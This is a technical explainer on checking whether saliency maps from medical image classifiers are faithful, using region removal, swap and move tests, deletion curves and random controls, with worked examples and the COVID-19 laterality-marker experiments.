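# Testing saliency maps in medical image classifiers by moving or altering the regions they highlight

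## Saliency maps in diagnostic classifiers and what a faithful one would show

A saliency map gives each pixel or patch of an image a score meant to show how much it contributed to an image classifier's output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the image. In medical imaging, the image is typically a chest radiograph, a mammogram or a slice of a CT or MRI scan, and the classifier is a neural network that estimates whether a disease is present. To check whether the estimate depended on the regions the map highlights, researchers can blank out a highlighted region, exchange it with part of another image or move it elsewhere in the same image, and then run the classifier again.

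Faithfulness matters in practice because clinicians see these maps. According to Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, they routinely accompany mammography classifiers, and readers take a map that highlights the lesion as evidence that the malignancy score is based on the cancer. Developers also use maps to argue that a model is sound. *CovidAID* (2020), which presented a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest radiographs, offered them as an additional check against overfitting.

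### The classifier's output

For each finding, the network computes a raw score z, the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a threshold turns the probability into a yes or a no. The log odds of a probability are log(p/(1 − p)), and for a sigmoid output they equal z. (A network that chooses among several exclusive classes normalizes its scores jointly, so there the log odds have to come from p.)

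Log odds are the better scale for comparing changes, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. A rise of one unit in log odds takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.990 only to 0.996, so the second change looks much smaller on the probability scale.

### Ways of computing a map

The oldest saliency method in common use takes the gradient of the class score z with respect to the input, s_i = ∂z/∂x_i for pixel i. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed this gradient with a single backward pass through the network. It measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in a pixel, so it can be zero even for a pixel that matters a great deal.

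Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), addresses that by accumulating gradients along a straight path from a baseline image b, often plain black, to the real image x:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's outputs on the image x and the baseline b. Expected Gradients averages these scores over many baselines. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used the COVID-negative radiographs in its training data as baselines.

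Grad-CAM works deeper in the network, usually at the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids A^k called feature maps. It averages the gradient of the score over all positions of each grid to get one weight α_k. The map is max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k), which software enlarges to the size of the image, so the result is blurry. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network on chest radiographs. It reduces a 320 × 320 image to a 10 × 10 grid, so each cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

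Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers one part of the image, records how far the score falls, and slides the cover along, which requires a full run of the network at every position. Jaheen blurred a 12.5 mm window and moved it in 6 mm steps. Because an occlusion map is already built from small alteration tests, a later test that covers regions in much the same way will tend to produce results that match the map.

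SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. On images, it often works with segments, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels. It credits segment j with its average effect on the classifier's output f when it is added to the segments already visible: φ_j = E[f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)], where S is the set of segments that come before j in a random order. The method fills the hidden segments with substitute pixel values. SHAP values can also be estimated in other ways. For example, Chapagai and colleagues estimated them pixel by pixel with expected gradients.

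Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and in every layer they compute attention weights that govern how much each patch draws on the others. Attention rollout multiplies these weight matrices across layers to approximate how information travels from the patches to the output. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that rollout is not tied to any output class, so it produces the same map for "malignant" and "no lesion".

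### Localization, plausibility and faithfulness

A chest radiograph might show a small nodule in the right upper lung and, in one corner, the letter "L" that technicians place to mark the patient's left side. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 for a nodule, and the saliency map is brightest over the nodule.

Localization measures whether the map highlights the lesion. A radiologist outlines the nodule, and a simple score such as the pointing game checks whether the map's brightest pixel falls inside the outline, as it does here. This check doesn't require running the classifier again.

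Plausibility is how well the map matches what a human expert would point to. When the image contains an outlined nodule, this is close to localization, but an expert can also judge a map when there is no lesion, most importantly when the classifier reports a false positive. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the chest and compared correct with false positive findings. For the convolutional network, the median concentration at each of three sites was between 1.55 and 1.67 times that of a uniform map for both kinds of finding. A reader who was reassured by a map that highlighted the right part of the body would therefore have been reassured about most of the errors too.

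Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used. If someone painted healthy lung over the nodule and the probability stayed at 0.9, the map would be unfaithful, even if it looked convincing. Poolpol and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a faithful explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), an audit of medical vision-language models, includes localization in its definition and counts a heat map as faithful only if it also overlaps the annotated finding better than control boxes do. Without that localization requirement, a map can be faithful and still highlight something medically worthless.

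DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 as several published systems had, with positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so the networks could separate the classes using any consistent difference between the collections. The saliency maps often highlighted the laterality markers, the "L" and "R" letters, whose style differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the outputs shifted far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The maps had therefore correctly identified the markers as an influence on the outputs, even though the markers are not a sign of infection. The experiment does not show whether the rest of each map was accurate.

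The marker in that study is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. Shortcuts matter because they often don't predict the label in data from elsewhere. On images from the other sources, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

A map can also be plausible but unfaithful. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this problem in Grad-CAM to the step that averages the gradients. For example, a network's last layer might read a single feature map with two positions, one over the nodule and one over the letter "L", with activations of 5 and 1 and weights of 0 and 4. The score is 5 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, and all of it comes from the letter. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which here equal the weights, to get 2. It then multiplies each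 activation by 2, which gives 10 at the nodule and 2 at the letter, so the radiologist sees a bright nodule even though the nodule added nothing to the score. HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each activation by its own weight and gives 0 at the nodule and 4 at the letter.

The fault cannot arise at the last convolutional layer of a network that averages each feature map over all positions before a single linear layer, because every position then has the same weight. DenseNet-121 has this design. It is a common choice for chest radiographs, and both DeGrave and colleagues and Chapagai and colleagues used it. But each cell of the last feature map draws on a wide area of the image, so a bright cell over a nodule is weaker evidence about the nodule's own pixels than it appears. Draelos and Carin ran their experiments on ordinary photographs, so they give no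 estimate of how often the fault misleads anyone in a clinic.

### Region-perturbation tests

A region-perturbation test tries to determine whether a saliency map is faithful by altering the image, since looking at the map cannot settle this. The tester chooses a binary mask M, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, often by keeping the pixels whose saliency exceeds some threshold. The tester then uses the mask to change the image x into x′ and runs the same model f on both. The result is the difference Δ = f(x) − f(x′), preferably in log odds.

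The operations change the pixels in different ways. Below, c stands for a fill, the pixel values used where content is missing.

| Operation | Altered image x′ |
|---|---|
| Remove | (1 − M)·x + M·c, with a neutral fill such as black, gray or a blur |
| Keep only | M·x + (1 − M)·c |
| Replace | (1 − M)·x + M·r, where r is other image content, such as healthy tissue |
| Swap | (1 − M)·x + M·y, while a second image y receives the region from x |
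| Move | fill at the source, the cut pixels at the destination, x everywhere else |

*Reading Race* (2021), a study of networks that recognize a patient's racial identity from medical images, used removal. The researchers thresholded each Grad-CAM heat map, drew the smallest rectangle around the highlighted pixels, masked it, and tested the original model on the masked radiographs. They also used the keep-only operation, testing a network on images of the lungs alone and of everything except the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues used a swap in their marker experiment, and in another experiment they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the radiograph.

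There is no sharp line between removing a region and replacing it. Jaheen filled the lesion and a 5 mm zone around it with values from the surrounding tissue, which is somewhere between a neutral fill and a realistic substitute. As a control, Jaheen subtracted the average drop caused by filling up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

A control is necessary because the altered image may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the images in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason. Suppose a black square over the nodule lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, a fall of 2.6 in log odds. If a black square of the same size over healthy lung lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7, a fall of 1.35, then about half of the original effect is attributable to the black square itself, and only the remaining 1.25 to hiding the nodule. This subtraction assumes that a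 black square is equally unusual in both places.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A single mask tests only one region, so *RISE* (2018) proposed two curves that test a map's whole ranking of pixels. For the deletion curve, the tester removes pixels in order, most salient first, and plots the model's confidence in the class after each step. For the insertion curve, the tester starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order. If the map ranks the pixels faithfully, confidence should drop sharply early in deletion and recover early in insertion. Each curve is scored by the area under it, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. A lower deletion score and a higher insertion score indicate a more faithful map.

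Here are invented figures for the radiograph with the nodule, in five steps of 20% of the pixels.

| Share of pixels removed or added | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, order from the map | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.345 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.565 |
| Insertion, order from the map | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.671 |

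The area comes from the trapezoid rule, which counts the two end values at half weight. For the top row it is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.025) = 0.345. This number means little without a comparison to the area for a random order, because it depends on the model's starting confidence and on how the model treats an image with nothing left in it.

The deletion and insertion curves both pass through out-of-distribution images, but deletion starts close to the real image, while insertion starts from a black one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason. The choice of fill can also hide any difference between maps. In breast MRI, Poolpol and colleagues found that every map they tested scored about the same as a random order when they filled deleted patches with a value far below the normal intensity range.

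Localization can also improve without a clear improvement in the insertion and deletion curves. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained brain tumor classifiers on MRI slices with and without an extra objective that rewards consistency in Grad-CAM maps when the image is flipped or cropped. With the objective, the share of maps that peaked inside the tumor rose from 27% to 36%. The insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion area worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. Both changes in area are smaller than the spread between the study's five data splits, and they compare two different networks, whose own confidence affects the areas. These figures therefore don't show whether the maps became more faithful.

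## What moving a region measures

A move test cuts the region that a saliency map highlights from its original place (the source), pastes it elsewhere in the same image (the destination) and compares the classifier's output before and after. The test checks the map only indirectly, because a move changes the image in more than one way. It removes content from the source, hides whatever was at the destination and puts the moved content in new surroundings, and each of these changes can shift the output.

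### The procedure

For an image x, a classifier f with its output in log odds, and a chosen saliency method, the steps are:

1. Run the classifier on x, record f(x) and compute the saliency map.
2. Threshold the map to get a binary mask. The pixels inside the mask are the source, A.
3. Choose a shift t, such as 60 pixels downward. Shifting A by t gives the destination, B, which should lie inside the image and not overlap A.
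4. Copy the pixels in A, then replace them with the fill c.
5. Paste the copied pixels at B. The result is the moved image x′.
6. Run the classifier on x′ and record f(x′) − f(x), which is negative if the output fell.
7. Compute a new saliency map for x′, using the same method and the same output class.

In symbols, x′_i = c_i for a pixel i in A, x′_i = x_(i−t) for a pixel in B, and x′_i = x_i everywhere else.

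The threshold in step 2 determines which pixels move. To locate objects in ordinary photographs, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, kept every pixel that scored at least the map's average and then discarded all but the largest connected patch. This rule would suit a move test because it leaves one piece to move, but it would drop a second lesion from the mask. Testers can also dilate the mask, enlarging it by a fixed distance in every direction, so that the whole lesion moves.

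### When the output should change and when the map should follow

Whether a tester should expect the output to change after the move, or the new map to highlight the content at its destination, depends on how the classifier uses position. If it responds to a lung nodule in the same way wherever the nodule lies, the output should stay the same and the new map should highlight the nodule at its destination. If it responds to nodules only in the upper lungs, moving one to the base of the lung should lower the output, and a faithful new map need not highlight it there.

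In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) worked out when a saliency map should move with the content it highlights. Let g be a transformation of the input x, such as a shift of the whole image. A classifier f is invariant to g if f(g·x) = f(x). They argue that the saliency map e of an invariant classifier should be equivariant, meaning that e(g·x) = g·e(x). For example, if shifting an electrocardiogram in time doesn't change the prediction of an abnormal heartbeat, the highlighted part of the signal should shift by the same amount. To score a saliency method, they average the cosine similarity between e(g·x) and g·e(x) over many transformations, and a score of 1 means the map follows perfectly. Some methods score lower. In one example, a classifier gave "T-shirt" the same probability before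 and after a transformation, but the map changed.

Their argument covers transformations that have an inverse. Pasting a patch over the destination has no inverse, because it erases the old content there. A faithful map is therefore not generally guaranteed to follow a moved region, even when the output stays the same. For example, a second nodule might be keeping the output high, and a faithful new map would then highlight that nodule.

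It is also weak evidence of faithfulness when a saliency map follows the moved content, since some maps computed without a classifier would do the same. In the mammography audit, Jaheen computed a conspicuity map by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one and keeping the positive values. This map marks small bright spots that stand out from their surroundings, so it would follow a bright nodule if someone moved it. A tester can compute the same kind of map for x′ and check whether the saliency map follows the content more closely than the conspicuity map does.

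### The argument from the output

The case for reading the output change as a test of faithfulness has three premises:

1. A faithful map marks the content that the classifier used.
2. Moving that content disrupts the classifier's use of it.
3. The output must therefore change more than it does when other regions of the same size move.

The last of these is partly a conclusion, but it also assumes that a higher saliency score means a larger effect on the output, so it needs its own justification.

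In premise 1, "used" can mean at least two things. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) distinguishes the smallest sufficient region, which alone allows a confident classification, from the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one. In its photograph of a seal, a small region containing parts of the face and whiskers was enough for more than 90% confidence, but the destroying region was much larger. A map that marked only the sufficient region would be correct in the first sense, but moving that region might leave enough of the seal behind to keep the classifier's confidence high.

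*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide an output among input features, traces many failures of saliency methods to unstated choices of this kind. For example, a gradient reflects only tiny changes to the input, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a change as large as moving a lesion. Before running a move test, the tester should decide whether the map is meant to show what was sufficient for the output, what was necessary for it, or how it responds to small changes.

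### Three hard cases for premise 2

Suppose a classifier divides a radiograph into patches, scores each patch for signs of a nodule with the same function, and outputs the highest score. The patch with the nodule scores 3.0 and every other patch scores −1.0. A map that highlights the nodule is faithful, because the nodule is the classifier's only evidence. If a tester moves the nodule intact into another patch and fills in the original patch, the new patch scores 3.0 and the original scores −1.0, so the output doesn't change. Covering the nodule would have lowered the output by 4.0. A tester who relied only on the move would wrongly reject the map.

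This classifier is simplified, but common networks partly resemble it. DenseNet-121 cannot distinguish positions once it averages its last feature maps, although its earlier layers can carry information about location.

Suppose a classifier outputs log odds of 10 × (b − 0.5), where b is the average brightness of one corner of the image on a scale from 0 to 1. The corner contains a bright letter "L" and has an average brightness of 0.8, so the output is 3.0. A faithful map highlights the corner. If the tester moves the corner patch into the lung and fills the original location with black, the output drops to −5.0. If the fill has an average brightness of 0.8, the output stays at 3.0. The classifier ignores the letter's shape, so the test result depends entirely on the fill's average brightness.

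With the same classifier, moving an irrelevant region can also make it look important. Suppose the tester moves a patch of healthy lung with a brightness of 0.3 into the corner. The output falls by 5.0, to −2.0, because of what the patch covered, even though a faithful map would give the healthy lung a score of zero. A control region that happens to land in the corner can therefore make a faithful map look worse than chance.

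In the last case, the image has two nodules, and either is enough for a positive output. Suppose the patch classifier from before scores both nodules 3.0. Covering either one leaves the output at 3.0, and so does moving it to a place where it has no effect. Covering both lowers the output to −1.0. Testing one nodule at a time would suggest that the classifier uses neither. The Shapley value gives each nodule a score of 2.0. These scores add up to the total effect of 4.0, but removing one nodule alone has an effect of zero. The tester has to cover or move both regions together to find the evidence.

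The second source of evidence doesn't have to be a lesion. Akter and colleagues note that earlier work had predicted tumor type from non-tumor information in the brain MRI dataset they used. A classifier trained on such data could keep its output after a region is moved because it could use other cues.

Redundant evidence also means that a result applies only to the trained network that was tested. Żołna and colleagues describe a dataset in which each image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier can use only the left copy and another only the right, with the same accuracy. Covering the left copy would change the first classifier's output but not the second's.

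*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formalizes this kind of disagreement by proving that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one model relies more on the first of two features and an equally good model relies more on the second, no single ranking of the two can be faithful to both models. The ranking has to change from model to model or leave the pair unranked. A hospital that retrains its classifier would therefore need to repeat the move test, even if the accuracy stayed the same.

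### Splitting the change into three parts

Part of the trouble in these cases is that the raw change hides several effects that can cancel. Two extra images make it possible to separate them. Let x_B be the original image with fill over the destination only, and let x_AB be the image with fill over both the source and the destination. Then:

f(x′) − f(x) = [f(x_B) − f(x)] + [f(x_AB) − f(x_B)] + [f(x′) − f(x_AB)]

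The brackets contain, in order, the effects of covering the destination, removing the source content and pasting that content at the destination. The identity is exact for any classifier and any fill because the f(x_B) and f(x_AB) terms cancel.

Here are invented log odds for a radiograph with one nodule:

| Image | Log odds | Probability | Change from the row before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 3.0 | 0.95 | |
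| Destination covered, x_B | 2.7 | 0.94 | −0.3 |
| Destination and source covered, x_AB | 0.5 | 0.62 | −2.2 |
| Moved, x′ | 1.4 | 0.80 | +0.9 |

The raw change, 1.4 − 3.0 = −1.6, combines three effects, so it does not measure the nodule's contribution alone. The nodule added 2.2 to the output at the source, compared with the fill, and 0.9 at the destination. Covering the destination lowered the output by 0.3, independently of the nodule.

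For the classifier that takes the highest patch score, the covering effect is 0, the removal effect is −4.0 and the paste effect is +4.0. The raw change is zero, even though the nodule matters a great deal, because it matters equally in both places.

The order of the steps changes the individual terms but not their sum. Suppose the radiograph with only the source covered has log odds of 0.6. If the tester covers the source first, the removal effect becomes −2.4 and the covering effect −0.1, while the paste effect stays at +0.9. The removal effect changes because the classifier combines evidence from the two places, so the effect of hiding one depends on whether the other is still visible.

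Pasting the content before removing the original can make a much larger difference, because the image then contains two copies of the nodule until the original is removed. With the highest-score classifier, neither adding the second copy nor removing the original changes the output, so both effects are zero. The other order gave −4.0 and +4.0. Covering both places before pasting avoids this problem, because the image never contains more than one copy of the moved content.

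The paste effect still combines the effect of the nodule itself with the effects of its new position, its new neighboring tissue, and any mismatch at the border of the pasted patch. The removal effect likewise combines the loss of the nodule with the effects of the fill and its border.

### Controls

One control is to cut the region out and paste it back in place. If the software copies the pixels exactly, this restores the original image, so every classifier's output must stay the same. An exact repaste can catch programming errors, such as an accidental change in brightness, but it cannot measure the effect of a visible seam. The control is more informative if the software blends or resamples pixels when pasting, because the region is still in its original surroundings and any change in the output is due to that processing.

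A second kind of control leaves the highlighted region in place and moves random regions of the same size and shape by the same shift. This extends Jaheen's control for filling to moves. The tester should also split each control move into its three effects. If removing random regions lowers the output by 0.4 on average, about 1.8 of the nodule's removal effect of 2.2 is specific to the nodule. The random regions should not overlap the highlighted region, and the tester should choose their destinations as carefully as their original locations, as the corner example shows.

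With enough random regions, the tester can also calculate how likely the highlighted region would be to rank first by chance. Suppose it has a larger removal effect than any of 19 random regions. If it were no different from the random ones, it would rank first among the 20 with a probability of 1/20, or 5%. This calculation assumes that the highlighted region was as likely as any other to rank first, which may not hold if, for example, it is much brighter than the rest.

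The tester can separate the nodule's effect from the general effect of pasting by keeping the source covered and pasting a neutral patch, such as healthy lung of the same shape, at the destination. In the worked example, suppose the image with the neutral patch has log odds of 0.7. The image with the nodule at the destination has log odds of 1.4, so the nodule adds 0.7 there compared with healthy lung. The other 0.2 of the paste effect comes from replacing the fill with lung tissue. If the neutral patch has a seam similar to the nodule's, the comparison also removes much of the seam's effect.

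Moving the region to several destinations helps show whether one unusual location caused the result. The tester should report the paste effect at each destination, because an average could hide one where the effect is close to zero. But moving a region in a radiograph nearly always changes the anatomy around it too, so adding destinations doesn't by itself separate the effect of position from the effect of surrounding anatomy. When the map highlights several regions, the tester also needs to cover them all at once to check whether they contain redundant evidence.

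### Interpreting the results

The table assumes that the tester has run these controls and expressed the changes in log odds.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall on removal, similar rise on pasting | The content affects the output in both places | Whether the map has found all the evidence |
| Large fall on removal, little or no rise on pasting | The content has much less effect at the destination | Whether position, surrounding tissue or the seam is responsible |
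| Almost no change on removal or on pasting | Removing this region alone has little effect | Whether another region provides the same evidence |
| Large change when covering the destination | Something at the destination matters, or the fill itself affects the output | Whether the highlighted region matters |
| Random regions have equally large removal effects | The map has not picked out an unusually influential region | Whether the changes come from lost evidence or from the fill |
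| New map highlights the content at the destination | The saliency method responds to the content | Whether the classifier uses it |
| New map still highlights the source | Something about the source still affects the map | Whether that is its position, the fill or the border |

A region can have a removal effect much larger than that of random regions without being evidence of disease. Suppose a patch of lung has a brightness of 5, of which 2 comes from disease and 3 from the exposure of the radiograph. A patch of shoulder has a brightness of 3, all from the exposure. A classifier can subtract the shoulder's brightness from the lung's to get 2, the part that comes from disease. The shoulder has no association with the disease, but replacing it with black raises the score from 2 to 5.

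Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes many popular methods for assigning importance to suppressor variables, including SHAP, Integrated Gradients and pixel flipping (a form of deletion test). But highlighting the shoulder is correct if the goal is to learn what the classifier uses. The criticism applies when someone uses the map or the test result to learn about the disease.

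### Whether a higher score has to mean a larger change

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, treat a version of premise 3 as the core assumption behind saliency maps. In their test, they sort an image's pixels by saliency, divide them into equal groups and replace one group at a time with the image's mean value. For each pair of groups, they add the difference in saliency to a total if the group with the higher saliency also had the larger effect on the model's confidence, and subtract it if not. Dividing this total by the sum of all the differences gives a coefficient from −1 to 1.

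For example, suppose three groups have saliency totals of 6, 3 and 1, and replacing them lowers the confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The pairs contribute +3, +5 and −2, so the coefficient is 6/10 = 0.6. Wu and colleagues tested ten saliency methods on three datasets of ordinary images and report that most did poorly by this standard. They count this as a lack of faithfulness, which is reasonable if a faithful map is defined as one whose scores rank the effects of replacing pixels. In the two-nodule case, however, a map can describe the evidence sensibly and still fail to predict the effect of removing either nodule.

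Premise 3 must also specify an output class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM maps over all the classes in their breast MRI study, the area under the deletion curve worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while a random deletion order gave 0.512. A map of what matters to the classifier in general may therefore be a poor guide to which regions will change the output for "malignant".

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) presents a more basic difficulty. Its main theorem shows that scores from complete and linear saliency methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves when its input changes. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline, or to the average of that difference over several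 baselines. It is linear if, roughly, its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model.

Two classifiers that each take a single pixel as input show how this can happen. The pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black. The first classifier's output rises from 0 at black to 1 at a brightness of 0.4, then stays at 1 until 0.6. The second's rises from 0 at black to 2 at 0.4, then falls steadily to 0 at 0.6, passing through 1 at 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the pixel a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases. But changing the brightness by 0.1 has no effect on the first classifier's output and changes the second's by 1, so the score alone can't show which classifier is sensitive to the change.

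The theorem extends this to any rule for deciding between two hypotheses about the model's behavior from the scores alone. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "yes" when the output does respond to the change, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "no" when the output doesn't, both in the worst case over the allowed models. If the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks easily are, then specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. A person who ignored the map and answered "yes" at random with probability q would reach this limit, with a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q.

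The result applies only when some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. In the single-pixel example, the score would give the exact effect of turning the pixel black. A deletion test that uses the baseline as its fill is therefore partly protected, though with many pixels the scores can still miss interactions between regions. A move test is less protected, because even if its fill matches the baseline, the content pasted at the destination generally doesn't. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also extends the result to groups of features, so scoring whole regions instead of pixels does not by itself avoid the problem.

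For premise 3, this means that a complete and linear method can compute its scores correctly and still assign a high score to a region whose movement barely affects the output. When a move test finds such a region, it shows that the scores are a poor guide to this particular change, not that the method was implemented incorrectly. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that premise 3 fails for any given diagnostic network. It also doesn't cover Grad-CAM or attention rollout, which are not complete, but that doesn't guarantee that premise 3 holds for them.

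In experiments with image classifiers, Bilodeau and colleagues found that common saliency methods performed close to random guessing. They recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, because evaluating it repeatedly can work better than using a more complicated saliency method. A move test is a direct query, so their theorems undermine only the assumption that the map should have predicted the test's results, not the results themselves as measurements of the classifier.

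Some researchers have tried to design methods that avoid the theorem. *Prospector Heads* (2024) proposes one whose scores don't have to add up to the prediction, so it isn't complete. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) instead assigns scores to groups of features. It proves that networks which add up one contribution per feature cannot avoid errors on certain simple functions of interacting features, and that contributions from groups can reduce the error to zero. In the two-nodule classifier, for example, each nodule alone raises the output by 4, and both together also raise it by 4, so no pair of individual scores fits all three facts. Scores of 4 for each nodule and −4 for the pair do fit them. A move test of such an explanation would have to move each nodule separately and then both together.

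Other work suggests that the problem is broader than completeness and linearity. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. For tabular data, they prove that gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, and that SHAP values are not informative about decision trees in general. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as limits on the function's slope and curvature or on the tree's depth. An explanation can also become informative if its provider certifies that it holds throughout a neighborhood of the input. A move test would need a large neighborhood, because moving a region can change many pixels by a large amount.

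One way to avoid premise 3 is to use the map to predict the size of the change. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines a measure called infidelity, which lets the tester choose the alterations. The map assigns each pixel a weight φ_i, the effect on the output per unit of brightness. The predicted fall for a move is Σ_i φ_i (x_i − x′_i), and the actual fall is f(x) − f(x′). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two over many alterations. If a map predicted a fall of 2.5 for the worked example, where the output fell by 1.6, that move would contribute 0.9² = 0.81. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the assessment needs only the classifier's outputs for the original and altered images, so each move requires only one extra run.

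This makes the expected result precise, but a map that highlights healthy tissue can score well. For the classifier that takes the highest patch score, covering the nodule lowers the output by 4.0 and moving it has no effect. To match both results, a map needs weights at the nodule that account for a fall of 4.0 when it is removed, and weights at the destination that account for a rise of 4.0 when it arrives. If the tester used moves to every part of the lungs, the map with the lowest infidelity would have large weights throughout the lungs. Those weights would correctly show where a nodule could raise the output, but the map would no longer show which part of the original image had raised it.

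## Experiments that moved or swapped image regions

The marker swap and the shoulder move mentioned earlier both come from the study of COVID-19 classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2020 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a fuller account that includes tests on more radiographs.

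### The datasets, the network and the maps

Dataset I copied the approach of several published COVID-19 classifiers. Its positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 radiographs gathered from journal figures and websites, and its negative images were 112,120 radiographs from a single American hospital. The researchers built Dataset II to reduce the differences between the two classes. It combined 1,596 positive radiographs from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 negative radiographs from one hospital there. Some differences remained because the two Spanish collections also covered different periods.

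The main network was a DenseNet-121 pretrained to classify ordinary photographs. The researchers gave it 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other findings, and trained separate copies on the two datasets. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance).

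The network trained on Dataset I reached an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on Dataset II. Its advantage over chance fell from 0.492 to 0.26, which is the halving of predictive performance mentioned earlier. The AUC of the network trained on Dataset II fell from 0.995 on its own sources to 0.70 on Dataset I. These drops suggested that the networks relied on features specific to their training sources, but did not show which ones.

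The researchers looked for them with Expected Gradients saliency maps. The maps highlighted the laterality markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and sometimes the lungs. In one positive radiograph, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

The researchers found similar clues when they trained generative networks to make negative radiographs resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks often added, removed or altered markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. This shows only that the two classes differed in those respects, and a classifier might have ignored the differences. The researchers then edited the radiographs by hand to find out whether the classifiers used these differences.

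### The edits and their random controls

One experiment swapped the markers between one positive and one negative radiograph. Another moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative radiograph to its top corners, because positive images tended to show the shoulders at the upper border. The move was later repeated on a second negative radiograph.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Reported change | p-value |
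|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | 5.00 × 10⁻³ |
| Shoulders to the top corners, first negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | +6.57 | 5.00 × 10⁻³ |
| Shoulders to the top corners, second negative image | −8.75 | −3.33 | +5.42 | 7 × 10⁻³ |

(The two outputs printed for the first shoulder move differ by 6.47 rather than 6.57, so one of the three figures contains a small error. It makes no difference to the argument.)

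To judge whether changes of this size were unusual, the researchers made 1,000 similar edits to each image with randomly chosen patches. They swapped random patches of the same size as the markers, and for the shoulders they placed random patches of the same size in the same top corners. The resulting changes form a null distribution, the range of results to expect if the chosen region is not special.

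The p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random edits and r is the number that shifted the output further in the same direction than the tested edit did. For the positive image, 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ equals 1/1001, so no random swap lowered the output as much as the marker did (r = 0). For the negative image, 5.00 × 10⁻³ equals 5/1001, so r = 4. The two shoulder moves give r = 4 and r = 6.

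Adding 1 to both numbers treats the real edit as one more draw from the distribution. It also prevents a p-value of zero, which 1,000 random edits cannot justify. The smallest possible value is 1/1001, so the result for the positive image shows only that the marker ranked above every patch in the sample.

The largest change in the table was the 13.85 increase in the negative image's output, but four random swaps raised that output by more. No random swap matched the smaller change in the positive image, which was therefore more unusual. The method description gives no rule for keeping random patches away from the marker, so some of those four may have contained part of it. If so, the p-value for the negative image understates how unusual the marker's effect was.

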